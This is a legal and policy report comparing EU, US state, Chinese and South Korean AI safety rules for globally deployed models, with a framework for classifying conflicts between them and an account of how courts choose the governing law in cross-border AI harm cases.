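# Resolving Conflicting National AI Safety Requirements for Globally Deployed Models

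## What different countries require of the same AI model

Developers of large AI models usually train a model once and offer it in many countries, each of which writes its own laws for it. A globally deployed model is a single set of trained weights (the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output) available to users in many jurisdictions. Since 2023, China, the European Union, South Korea and several American states have adopted rules on how such models may behave, how developers must test them, and what developers must publish or report. These rules overlap a good deal. Where they differ, a developer can often satisfy all of them at extra cost, but sometimes it cannot, and one rule has to take precedence over another. Similar conflicts arise in contract disputes, data protection, finance and trade in goods, and the methods developed there range from rules about which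 country's law a court should apply to agreements under which one country accepts another's safety tests. How well these methods suit AI depends first on what each jurisdiction's laws require.

Suppose a company releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) on the same day in the EU, California, China and South Korea. This example is a little unrealistic for an American company. Fritz and Giardini, who run a Swiss-based tracker of digital regulation, point out that OpenAI pulled out of China in 2024. A Chinese developer would fit the example better.

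In the EU, the company must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. For a model of this class, it must also evaluate the model and address the gravest risks. In California, it must publish a safety framework and, by release day, a report on the model. Neither the EU nor California requires official approval for the release. In China, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before opening the service to the public, and the model's answers must stay within political limits. In South Korea, it must tell users that they are using generative AI, label the model's output and, if the training run was large enough, report its risk management to the science ministry.

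These requirements fall into three groups. Behaviour requirements govern what a model may output or do, evaluation requirements govern how the developer must test it, and disclosure requirements govern what the developer must publish or report. Requirements to label AI-generated content fit both the behaviour and disclosure groups, because the developer must alter the output to inform the user. The table counts them as behaviour requirements.

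| Jurisdiction | Behaviour | Evaluation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material; chatbots identify themselves; marks on generated content | Model evaluation with adversarial testing; assessment of systemic risks | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies; training-data summary; incident reports |
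| California (SB 53) | No limits on outputs | Developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | Safety framework; report with each new model; incident reports |
| New York (RAISE Act) | No limits on outputs | Much as in California | Safety framework; incident reports |
| Illinois (SB 315) | No limits on outputs | Outside evaluation compulsory | Safety framework; incident reports |
| China | Political and other content limits; visible and hidden labels | Security assessment before public release | Filing with the regulator; data and algorithm details on request |
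| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Notice to users; labels on generated content | Risk assessment and mitigation for the largest models | Results filed with the ministry |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The lower tier requires every provider (the act's word for the developer) to keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, and to give companies that build on the model the information they need. activeMind.legal's *Article 53* reproduces the wording. This tier also requires a copyright policy and a training-data summary, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

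The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the act defines mainly by the computation used in training. Their developers have four additional duties, set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

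The act words these four duties so broadly that a developer cannot be sure what counts as enough. Legislators left the detail to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document through which developers can show that they comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the act lets a developer evaluate its own model, while the Code requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet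 every requirement in the act and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The AI Office can demand information from a developer and, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, evaluate the model itself on either of two grounds. Either the information gathered so far does not settle whether the developer complies, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, on a preliminary finding of infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market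 before formal proceedings begin.

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). After incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that Brussels could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The staff available to enforce these rules is small. Soares counted 145 people in the AI Office in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

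Most of this concerns testing and paperwork, but the act also has rules on behaviour, and the newest is the clearest example. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and systems built for something else if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. A general image generator can fall into the second group, so its provider has to consider refusal training, filters and monitoring for misuse. The regulation leaves developers free to build the underlying technical capability, so the ban applies more to the product and its safeguards than to the weights.

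### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, frontier developers' obligations come from state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and to publish a transparency report by the time they release each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

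SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. It requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer whose framework promises little has few commitments to meet. The law also does not cover ordinary outputs. A separate California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires labels on synthetic images, audio and video, and the legislature had set it to take effect in August 2026.

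An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models in the state. According to CSIS, legislators removed that provision, the whistleblower protections and mandatory outside evaluation before the governor signed the bill in December 2025. The signed version is close to SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315 kept the requirement for an outside evaluation. It also requires evaluators to report a developer's non-compliance and exposes them to penalties. CSIS worries that this will discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations, which seems plausible for small groups with no legal department. For the developer of our single model, Illinois law requires an outside evaluation, the EU Code calls for one with exceptions, and California requires only disclosure of whether there was one. The developer could in principle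 use one evaluation for all three.

### China and South Korea

China regulates generative AI as a public information service. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power or endangers national security, and terrorist, obscene and discriminatory material. Any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This category could cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

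TC260-003, a 2024 technical document since replaced by a national standard, shows what the assessment involves. The provider assembles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content, and reviewers must find at least 90% of a sample of the answers acceptable. A second bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A third contains questions the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5%. A provider therefore cannot pass by making the model decline every political question.

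The test measures whether the model produces permitted speech, while evaluations in Europe and America mainly test for dangerous capabilities and large-scale harm. Both are called evaluations, but a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible label on synthetic content that could mislead the public, and must add a hidden label to the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code. The EU also requires machine-readable marks.

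South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and barely regulates what a model may say. Operators must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI, label generated output, and make realistic deepfakes clearly recognisable. Developers of systems above a computation threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. That penalty is trivial for a company that can pay an EU fine of 3% of turnover, and the ministry's real leverage is its power to investigate and issue corrective orders.

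### How each law reaches a foreign developer

Nearly all of these laws apply to companies with no office in the territory, but they do so on different grounds.

The EU's main test is whether a model is placed on its market. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is established. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to models that reach Europeans only inside another product. It also includes models that a company uses for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service it supplies or affect people's rights in the Union. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024).

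Under a second test in Article 2, the act applies to foreign providers and deployers if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If a firm in Ohio ranks job applicants with an AI tool and sends the ranking to its Paris office, the tool's provider may be subject to the act even if it has sold nothing in Europe. This test covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, so a developer that supplies only a model falls under the market test.

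South Korea's act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and it requires foreign companies above certain sizes to name a domestic representative. An effects test like this is potentially the widest of all, because it applies whether or not the developer meant to do business in the country. China's measures cover services offered to the public within its territory. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked by technical means, so the authorities don't have to pursue a company they cannot easily reach.

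New York's act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in whole or in part in the state. SB 53 has no such clause and defines the developers it covers by what they have trained. Under general American law, its reach over a developer in Paris, for example, would therefore depend on whether the company has enough contact with California for a court there to hear the case, and on how far the US Constitution lets one state regulate conduct elsewhere. The question has had little practical importance so far because so many of the leading developers are based in California.

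The developer of an open-weight model has the least control over where its model is used. Once the weights are on a public download site, users in all of these places can get them on the first day, and the developer can no longer choose where it does business.

### Regulators and private claimants

The duties described so far are all public regulation, in which an authority supervises a company and can fine it or order it to change its conduct. In a private dispute, a claimant sues for compensation or for performance of a contract. The claimant might be a user who received harmful medical advice from a model, or a business customer whose model did not perform as promised. The same output can lead to both regulatory action and a private lawsuit.

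The distinction matters because judges may apply another country's law in a private dispute, but regulators cannot enforce another country's law. A German court, for example, can decide a contract claim under English law if the parties chose it. The AI Office cannot fine a company for breaking SB 53, and California's attorney general cannot sue under the AI Act.

One reason is that a public authority has only the powers its own legislature gave it, and the AI Act gives the AI Office the power to enforce that Act. Another is an old rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated for the US Supreme Court in *The Antelope* in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Common-law courts have extended it to foreign taxes and, more controversially, to other foreign public law. International law adds a territorial limit. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International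 Justice allowed states considerable freedom to make law about events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission.

The Commission may therefore write rules for a developer in San Francisco, but it may not send inspectors there uninvited. Its leverage comes from what the company has or wants in Europe, such as assets, a representative, or access to customers. This is also why no regulator has to check for conflicts with foreign demands before making its own. Only the developer is subject to all the rules at once, and a court's choice between laws in a private suit does not release it from any regulator's order.

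### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The duty for chatbots to identify themselves also began in August 2026.

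The Digital Omnibus, the regulation that added the new image ban to the act, also postponed other parts of it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028. Providers of systems already on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The image ban took effect the same day, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

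These delays change little for the developer of a new frontier model, because they mostly concern finished systems in sensitive uses. Developers of older models have more time, because the European Commission will not apply the act to models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027.

In the United States, SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's act begins to apply in January 2027, which CSIS mistakenly gives as the date for SB 53. Illinois's bill had won approval by June 2026.

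Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The federal government has used other powers over frontier models. In June 2026, for example, an export directive cut off non-citizens from two Anthropic models.

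Two federal proposals would displace state law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and borrow much of their content. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill in September. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, a decision the company could contest in federal court. The senators had not yet published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have.

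### Agreement on method, disagreement on scope

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills (one of them California's vetoed SB 1047), the safety chapter of the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Throughout, they call on developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess a model's dangerous capabilities, and mitigate the risks they find. CSIS doubts that these shared measures spread from the EU. It says the same companies, academics and advocacy groups helped draft the texts on both sides of the Atlantic, and that the texts developed together.

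The EU framework covers more risks and more models than the American ones. American bills concentrate on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over the AI. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and it counts environmental harm among serious incidents. Using public estimates of training computation in May 2026, CSIS found three models above the American laws' threshold and about fifteen more that only the EU's upper tier would cover. The count omits models with no outside estimate of their computation, so the proportion is more useful than the totals.

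The differences in scope look manageable for a developer that sells in both the EU and the United States, because one safety framework that covers the EU's longer list of risks would exceed what the American states require. But the CSIS sample doesn't include China or South Korea. The Korean act fits the pattern reasonably well. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and mitigate risks, though they report the results to a ministry and need not publish them.

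China's AI rules cover what a model says. Fritz and Giardini coded 70 kinds of requirement across eleven AI rulebooks, when South Korea's law was still a bill, and found that governments with the same stated principles imposed different duties. Both China and the EU pursue fairness through rules on discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight. On discrimination, China requires providers to stop a model from generating ethnically discriminatory content, while the EU bans practices such as social scoring and requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against biased training data. A developer could meet all of these requirements with the same model, but a longer safety framework would not be enough, because the developer would also have to change what the model says.

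## When two requirements cannot both be met

People use the word "conflict" for two different situations. In one, a developer can satisfy both the EU and California by spending money to lengthen its safety framework. In the other, a developer changes its model's answers to satisfy one government, and the new answers may break another government's rules, which extra spending may not fix.

Two requirements are in direct conflict if a developer cannot meet both. They are a cumulative burden if they differ but a developer can meet both at extra cost. They are in policy conflict if a developer can meet both, but meeting one defeats the purpose of the other.

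Many complaints about diverging AI rules are about the combined burden of complying with them. In *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law student Aryan Sharma argues that companies cannot work smoothly under EU, Chinese and American rules without "major financial recalibration". Sharma expects mid-sized firms to stay out of some markets or risk breaking the law. For a small company, such costs may matter as much as a direct conflict between rules. But Sharma gives no example of two rules that would be impossible to follow together for a company with enough lawyers and engineers.

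### A test for any pair of rules

Let X be the set of all ways a developer could build and run its model, and let P(i) be the subset that state i permits.

If the developer can separate its conduct by country, it can choose a member of P(i) for users in each state i. This is impossible only if some P(i) is empty, which would mean that state i had made contradictory rules. If the developer cannot separate its conduct, it needs one way of running the model that every state permits, which is a member of the intersection P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ … ∩ P(n). If that intersection is empty, the requirements are in direct conflict.

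X has to exclude the option of quitting a market. A company that sells nothing in a country breaks few of its rules, so almost no requirements would conflict if that option were included. The US Supreme Court made the same exclusion in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), when it rejected the argument that a drug maker could reconcile contradictory federal and state duties by no longer selling the drug.

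The other two categories need a second set. Let G(i) contain the ways of running the model that achieve the purpose of state i's rule. For two states, the test runs as follows:

1. Can the developer lawfully give each state's users a different version? If so, the pair is at most a cumulative burden, namely the cost of keeping two versions.
2. If not, does P(1) ∩ P(2) have any members? If it has none, the pair is a direct conflict.
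3. If it has members, does at least one of them also lie in both G(1) and G(2)? If none does, the pair is a policy conflict. If one does, the pair is at most a cumulative burden.

Lawyers routinely work out what a rule permits, but its purpose is harder to determine because legislatures often have several purposes at once. A law's sponsors and opponents will also describe its purpose differently.

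Suppose a chatbot can either label its answers as AI-generated or leave them unlabelled, and can either answer or refuse questions about elections. One state, North, requires the label. Another, South, forbids answers about elections and has no rule on labels.

| Version of the chatbot | Lawful in North | Lawful in South | Lawful in North after an amendment requiring answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, answers election questions | Yes | No | Yes |
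| Label, refuses them | Yes | Yes | No |
| No label, answers them | No | No | No |
| No label, refuses them | No | Yes | No |

If the developer can tell North's users from South's, it can run the labelled chatbot that answers in North and either of the refusing versions in South. If one version has to serve everyone, only the labelled chatbot that refuses obeys both laws, and North's voters lose a source of election news. Whether this is worse than a cumulative burden depends on why North wanted labels. If the aim was to let voters get election news from chatbots and know what they were reading, a chatbot that refuses defeats that aim, and the two laws are in a policy conflict.

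Now suppose North amends its law to require answers about elections. A developer that runs a separate version in each state doesn't need to change anything, because its chatbot in North already complies, but a developer that runs a single version faces a direct conflict, because no version is lawful in both states.

Checking rules two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a medical question with a refusal, an answer with a warning, or a plain answer. State A forbids plain answers, state B forbids refusals, and state C forbids warnings to avoid frightening patients away from treatment. A and B both permit the answer with a warning, B and C both permit the plain answer, and A and C both permit the refusal, but no response satisfies all three. A developer that operates in dozens of countries therefore has to test the rules together.

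Real models are separable in some features and not in others. A developer can change a label, or the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), for only some users. But all users share one set of weights, so a change to the training data affects everyone. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law discussed below, it complained that it would have to alter both its training data and its system prompts, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If so, xAI could have limited the new prompts to users in Colorado, but the new training data would have affected users everywhere. Publication is also inseparable, because anyone in Beijing can read a report that a developer publishes for California.

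The law can also prevent a developer from offering different versions in different states, even when doing so is technically possible. If a state forbade a developer to offer some version anywhere in the world, giving that state's own users a compliant version would not be enough. P(i) would then limit the whole combination of versions the developer offers.

### What lawyers call a conflict

In American law, such conflicts usually arise between federal and state requirements. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Courts recognise two kinds of conflict for this purpose.

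Impossibility preemption corresponds to direct conflict. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules judged the maturity of Florida avocados by picking date and size, while California turned away avocados with less than 8% oil. The Supreme Court found no impossibility, because growers could leave the fruit on the trees until it met both standards, so their burden was cumulative. The Court said that meeting both standards would be impossible if federal rules banned avocados with more than 7% oil. ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, cites *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) as a case of actual impossibility. Federal rules prevented makers of generic drugs from changing their labels on their own, and state law held them liable for not changing them.

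Obstacle preemption is close to policy conflict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had let car makers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices because they wanted a mix of devices phased in gradually. An injured driver argued that local tort law required Honda to have fitted an airbag. Honda could have obeyed both the federal rule and the tort rule by putting airbags in every car. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the tort rule anyway, because the tort rule would have defeated the federal plan for a mix.

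A leading American case on conflicts between countries' laws is *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Several states and private plaintiffs accused insurers, including reinsurers in London, of conspiring to restrict the liability cover available in the United States. The London companies replied that their conduct was lawful under the regime Parliament had set up for their industry. The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that there was no "true conflict" because British law did not require anything that American law prohibited. A foreign law that merely permits the conduct therefore does not create a true conflict. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that this approach gave no weight to Britain's interest in regulating its own insurance market unless Britain had compelled the conduct.

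Brainerd Currie, an American law professor who developed interest analysis, a method for choosing which law governs a case, used "true conflict" in a different sense. For Currie, a true conflict exists when each state would advance a policy of its own by applying its law to the case. If only one state would, the conflict is false, however much the wording of the two laws differs.

Suppose one state makes developers pay for harm caused by a model's medical advice, and another caps their liability to attract AI companies. A developer can comply with both laws by paying in full, so there is no true conflict in the *Hartford Fire* sense. But there is a true conflict in Currie's sense if a patient from the first state sues a developer from the second, because both states have a policy at stake and the court can apply only one rule. A lawyer who reports "no true conflict" between two AI laws may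 mean only that a company can comply with both.

### The FTC's accuracy statement and Colorado's AI Act

The dispute over Colorado's AI Act illustrates the test well because so many lawyers have argued about whether a company could obey both federal and state authorities. If federal and Colorado law really did conflict, Colorado's would yield. That remedy is not available between countries, because no such rule ranks Chinese and American law.

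From 30 June 2026, Colorado's original act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and the companies that use their systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). The term included unintended differences in how a system's decisions affect people of different races or sexes. A company whose model ranked loan applicants, for example, might have had to check the rankings for such differences and change the model to reduce them.

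President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out this act. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC responded in July 2026 by proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

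Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which are those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC reads AI companies' marketing, including slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", as a promise that a system aims for the best output that technology and resources allow. It argues that consumers rely on this promise. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency cites one developer's finding that users accept over 90% of outputs without checking them.

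Under this theory, a company deceives users if it deliberately steers its model towards some other goal without telling them. The motive makes no difference, so steering to avoid liability in Colorado is as deceptive as steering out of political conviction. The theory does not cover hallucinations (false statements a model produces by mistake), because they come from the limits of the technology rather than a design choice.

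The FTC's theory has weak points even apart from Colorado. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objects that much of the quoted marketing is puffery that the FTC's own standards would disregard. Sayyed, who once directed the agency's policy planning office, adds that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence before it can attribute one implied promise to a whole industry. ICLE notes that the major providers expressly warn users about errors. A comment from State Attorneys General (2026) supports at least part of the FTC's case, agreeing that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements.

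Suppose, though, that the FTC is right about deception. Suppose also that Colorado's original act really required altered outputs, and that the alterations made them less accurate. Then the two rules sort the possible versions of a model like this:

| Version of the model | Lawful under Colorado's original act | Lawful under the FTC's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Altered outputs, users told | Yes | Yes |
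| Altered outputs, users not told | Yes | No |
| Unaltered outputs, no notice | No | Yes |
| Unaltered outputs, false notice of alteration | No | No |

The option in the first row is lawful under both requirements, so they don't directly conflict. The FTC objects when a model behaves differently from what the company led users to expect, and the company can fix that by correcting the expectation. It could show the same notice to every user in the country, so it doesn't need to separate Coloradans from anyone else.

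The FTC accepts that disclosure can change consumers' expectations, but its requirements are strict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that a notice may not suffice if it is in the terms of service or if later marketing obscures it. The firm is unsure whether stating that outputs follow applicable law, including anti-discrimination law, would be enough. Steptoe suggests a persistent, prominent statement that the system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy that consumers expect. Few companies would want that statement on their product, so disclosure may be a heavy commercial burden even though it is legally available.

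The two assumptions made in the FTC's favour are also doubtful. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the NCLC, a consumer law centre that represents low-income clients, disputes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, expects Colorado to argue that its law stops models from repeating distortions in old hiring and lending data. If an adjustment improves a model's predictions, users have lost nothing they expected, and the company may have little to disclose.

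### The critics' reply on preemption

When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it described Colorado's law as "impliedly preempted", but only to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that this commits the agency to little, since it does not assert that any state law actually conflicts. Sayyed, Moriarty and ICLE all conclude that impossibility preemption fails. Sayyed and Moriarty reason that a company can follow Colorado's law and disclose that it does so. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, cites the long-standing view that state consumer laws are valid unless they cannot coexist with the federal law.

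The FTC would have to rely instead on obstacle preemption, which this report calls policy conflict. Arnold & Porter suggest it might argue that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely, because the law pushes developers to alter outputs in ways they would find hard to disclose fully or consistently. Sayyed answers that disclosure is still possible even when it is burdensome. ICLE adds that the FTC's main precedent, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, concerned a comprehensive federal scheme for natural gas, whereas Section 5 has coexisted with state consumer law for decades.

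Sayyed and ICLE seem to have the stronger argument, although that depends on how one understands the federal purpose. If Section 5 exists to keep companies from misleading people, a clear notice serves that purpose, with the small difficulty that users who rarely check answers may well ignore it. If the purpose is to keep states from influencing what models say, Colorado's law defeats it whatever the company discloses. But that purpose comes from the executive order, and Congress has not put it into the FTC Act.

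Jung and Sayyed also object that a policy statement binds nobody. The FTC would need a formal rule to create an obligation that could displace state law, and Jung estimates that issuing one could easily take several years.

xAI sued Colorado on other grounds, arguing that the act violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. If either argument had succeeded, the state's requirement would have been void, and nobody would have needed to ask whether a company could obey both it and Section 5.

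Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, is dated 14 May 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026). According to Moriarty, it judges bias by the standards of existing federal and state civil rights laws. The FTC sees no relevant difference between the two versions, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. The agency is concerned that AI companies could still be liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways.

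The FTC's statement remains a proposal. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register entry gives no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### Chinese political limits and a duty not to mislead

In 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent letters warning American technology companies about foreign laws. China's rules on political content pose a harder problem than Colorado's act, because Chinese authorities may object even to a notice to users.

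Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. China's rules keep the model from giving a full account. Suppose another country forbids developers to mislead users about the accuracy of a model's answers, much as the FTC interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act. Presenting China's official version of events as a complete and neutral answer would break that rule.

The developer can comply with both requirements by running a separate service in China. The Chinese service stays within the political limits, and the foreign service gives the full account. China's measures cover services offered to the public in its territory, and a consumer protection duty normally protects consumers in the country that imposes it.

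A model that answers everyone in the same way can give neither the full account nor the unqualified official version. The developer might try the solution that worked for Colorado and add a notice that Chinese content rules shape the answer. The notice would correct users' expectations abroad, but its legal status in China is uncertain. None of the Chinese rules described earlier expressly forbids it, but it would tell users that something is missing, and a regulator could well treat it as prohibited content. Sharma notes that Chinese content rules take shape through administrative interpretation, so a developer could not tell from the text of the rules whether the notice is allowed. Even if the regulator allowed it, the two requirements would still be in a policy conflict, because the notice would undermine the control that the Chinese rules exist to maintain.

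The developer might instead have the model refuse the question without giving a reason, which avoids making a false statement. But Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal turns users away from their objective just as an undisclosed political goal does, so a strict reading of the duty might also prohibit refusals. China's 2024 security test also capped refusals of permitted questions, including some about its political system. For those questions, the developer may be unable to use either a refusal or a notice. If the only answer China accepts would also mislead users abroad, no response meets both requirements and the conflict is direct.

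How often two requirements cannot both be met depends partly on how broadly the duty not to mislead applies. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asks the FTC to treat undisclosed influence by adversarial governments as a possible material omission. It also wants labels on answers that rely heavily on those governments' sources. FDD is mainly worried about state media in the data behind American chatbots, but its proposal would also cover Chinese models. It could require the notice that Chinese regulators are most likely to reject.

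American free-speech law, however, may protect a model's slanted answers. ICLE cites *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, in which a federal court in New York treated a Chinese search engine's alleged exclusion of pro-democracy material as protected editorial judgment. If courts take the same view of chatbots, American authorities could punish false claims about a model but not the political slant of its answers. A Chinese developer that never advertised its model as neutral or complete might then comply with American law without any notice.

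ICLE also gives weight to general disclaimers, such as the warning in the Chinese company DeepSeek's terms that outputs "may contain errors or omissions". That seems a weak defence for deliberate political limits, because users would not learn from a warning about mistakes that the developer left something out on purpose. The FTC's theory depends on this difference between mistakes and deliberate omissions.

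Open-weight models come closest to being one model for everyone. Political limits that a developer has trained into the weights stay in every downloaded copy unless someone retrains the model. A notice on the developer's own website or app isn't part of the download, so another company that puts the model into its own product decides whether its customers see the notice.

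## How courts choose which country's law applies

When a model harms someone in another country, a court may have to choose between two countries' laws. The rules for making that choice are old and well tested. They are part of private international law, or conflict of laws, which also covers whether a court can hear such a dispute and whether it should enforce a foreign judgment. Each country has its own rules, though EU members share most of theirs.

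Suppose a California developer releases a chatbot worldwide in January 2027. The company has published and followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires. A subscriber in Lyon asks the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. It tells her she can, and the combination damages her kidneys. She sues the developer for her medical costs and lost wages.

### Where she can sue

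A court in Lyon first decides whether it has jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. Brussels Ia, the EU's regulation on jurisdiction, mostly covers defendants based in the EU and leaves other defendants to each member state's own rules. The AI Act has no jurisdiction rule. Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, warned that victims of AI harm might therefore find no European court able to hear their case, even when the act binds the foreign company.

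Our subscriber is in a better position than that. Under an exception in Brussels Ia, consumers may sue at home if the company directs its business at their country. A website does not meet this test just by being accessible in France, but one with French text and prices in euros probably does. If the exception did not apply, Article 14 of the French Civil Code would let her sue a foreign company in France simply because she is a French national. Henckel's warning matters more for people who are not the developer's customers and live in a country with narrower rules.

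### What kind of claim it is

The court then puts the claim into a legal category, a step called characterisation, because each category has its own rule for finding the governing law. A complaint that the chatbot did not perform as promised is a contract claim and falls under the EU's Rome I Regulation. A claim that a defective product injured someone is non-contractual, even when the victim bought the product from the defendant, so it falls under Rome II, *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007). Rome II excludes defamation and privacy violations, both of which a chatbot can easily commit. If the chatbot had falsely called the subscriber a criminal, France's national rules would have determined the governing law.

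Rome II has a special rule for products but does not define "product". Henckel and Poesen, in *Jigsaw Pieces Falling into Place*, take the definition from the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes producers pay for harm from defective products without requiring proof of fault. The revised directive expressly includes software and AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it applies to a model released in January 2027.

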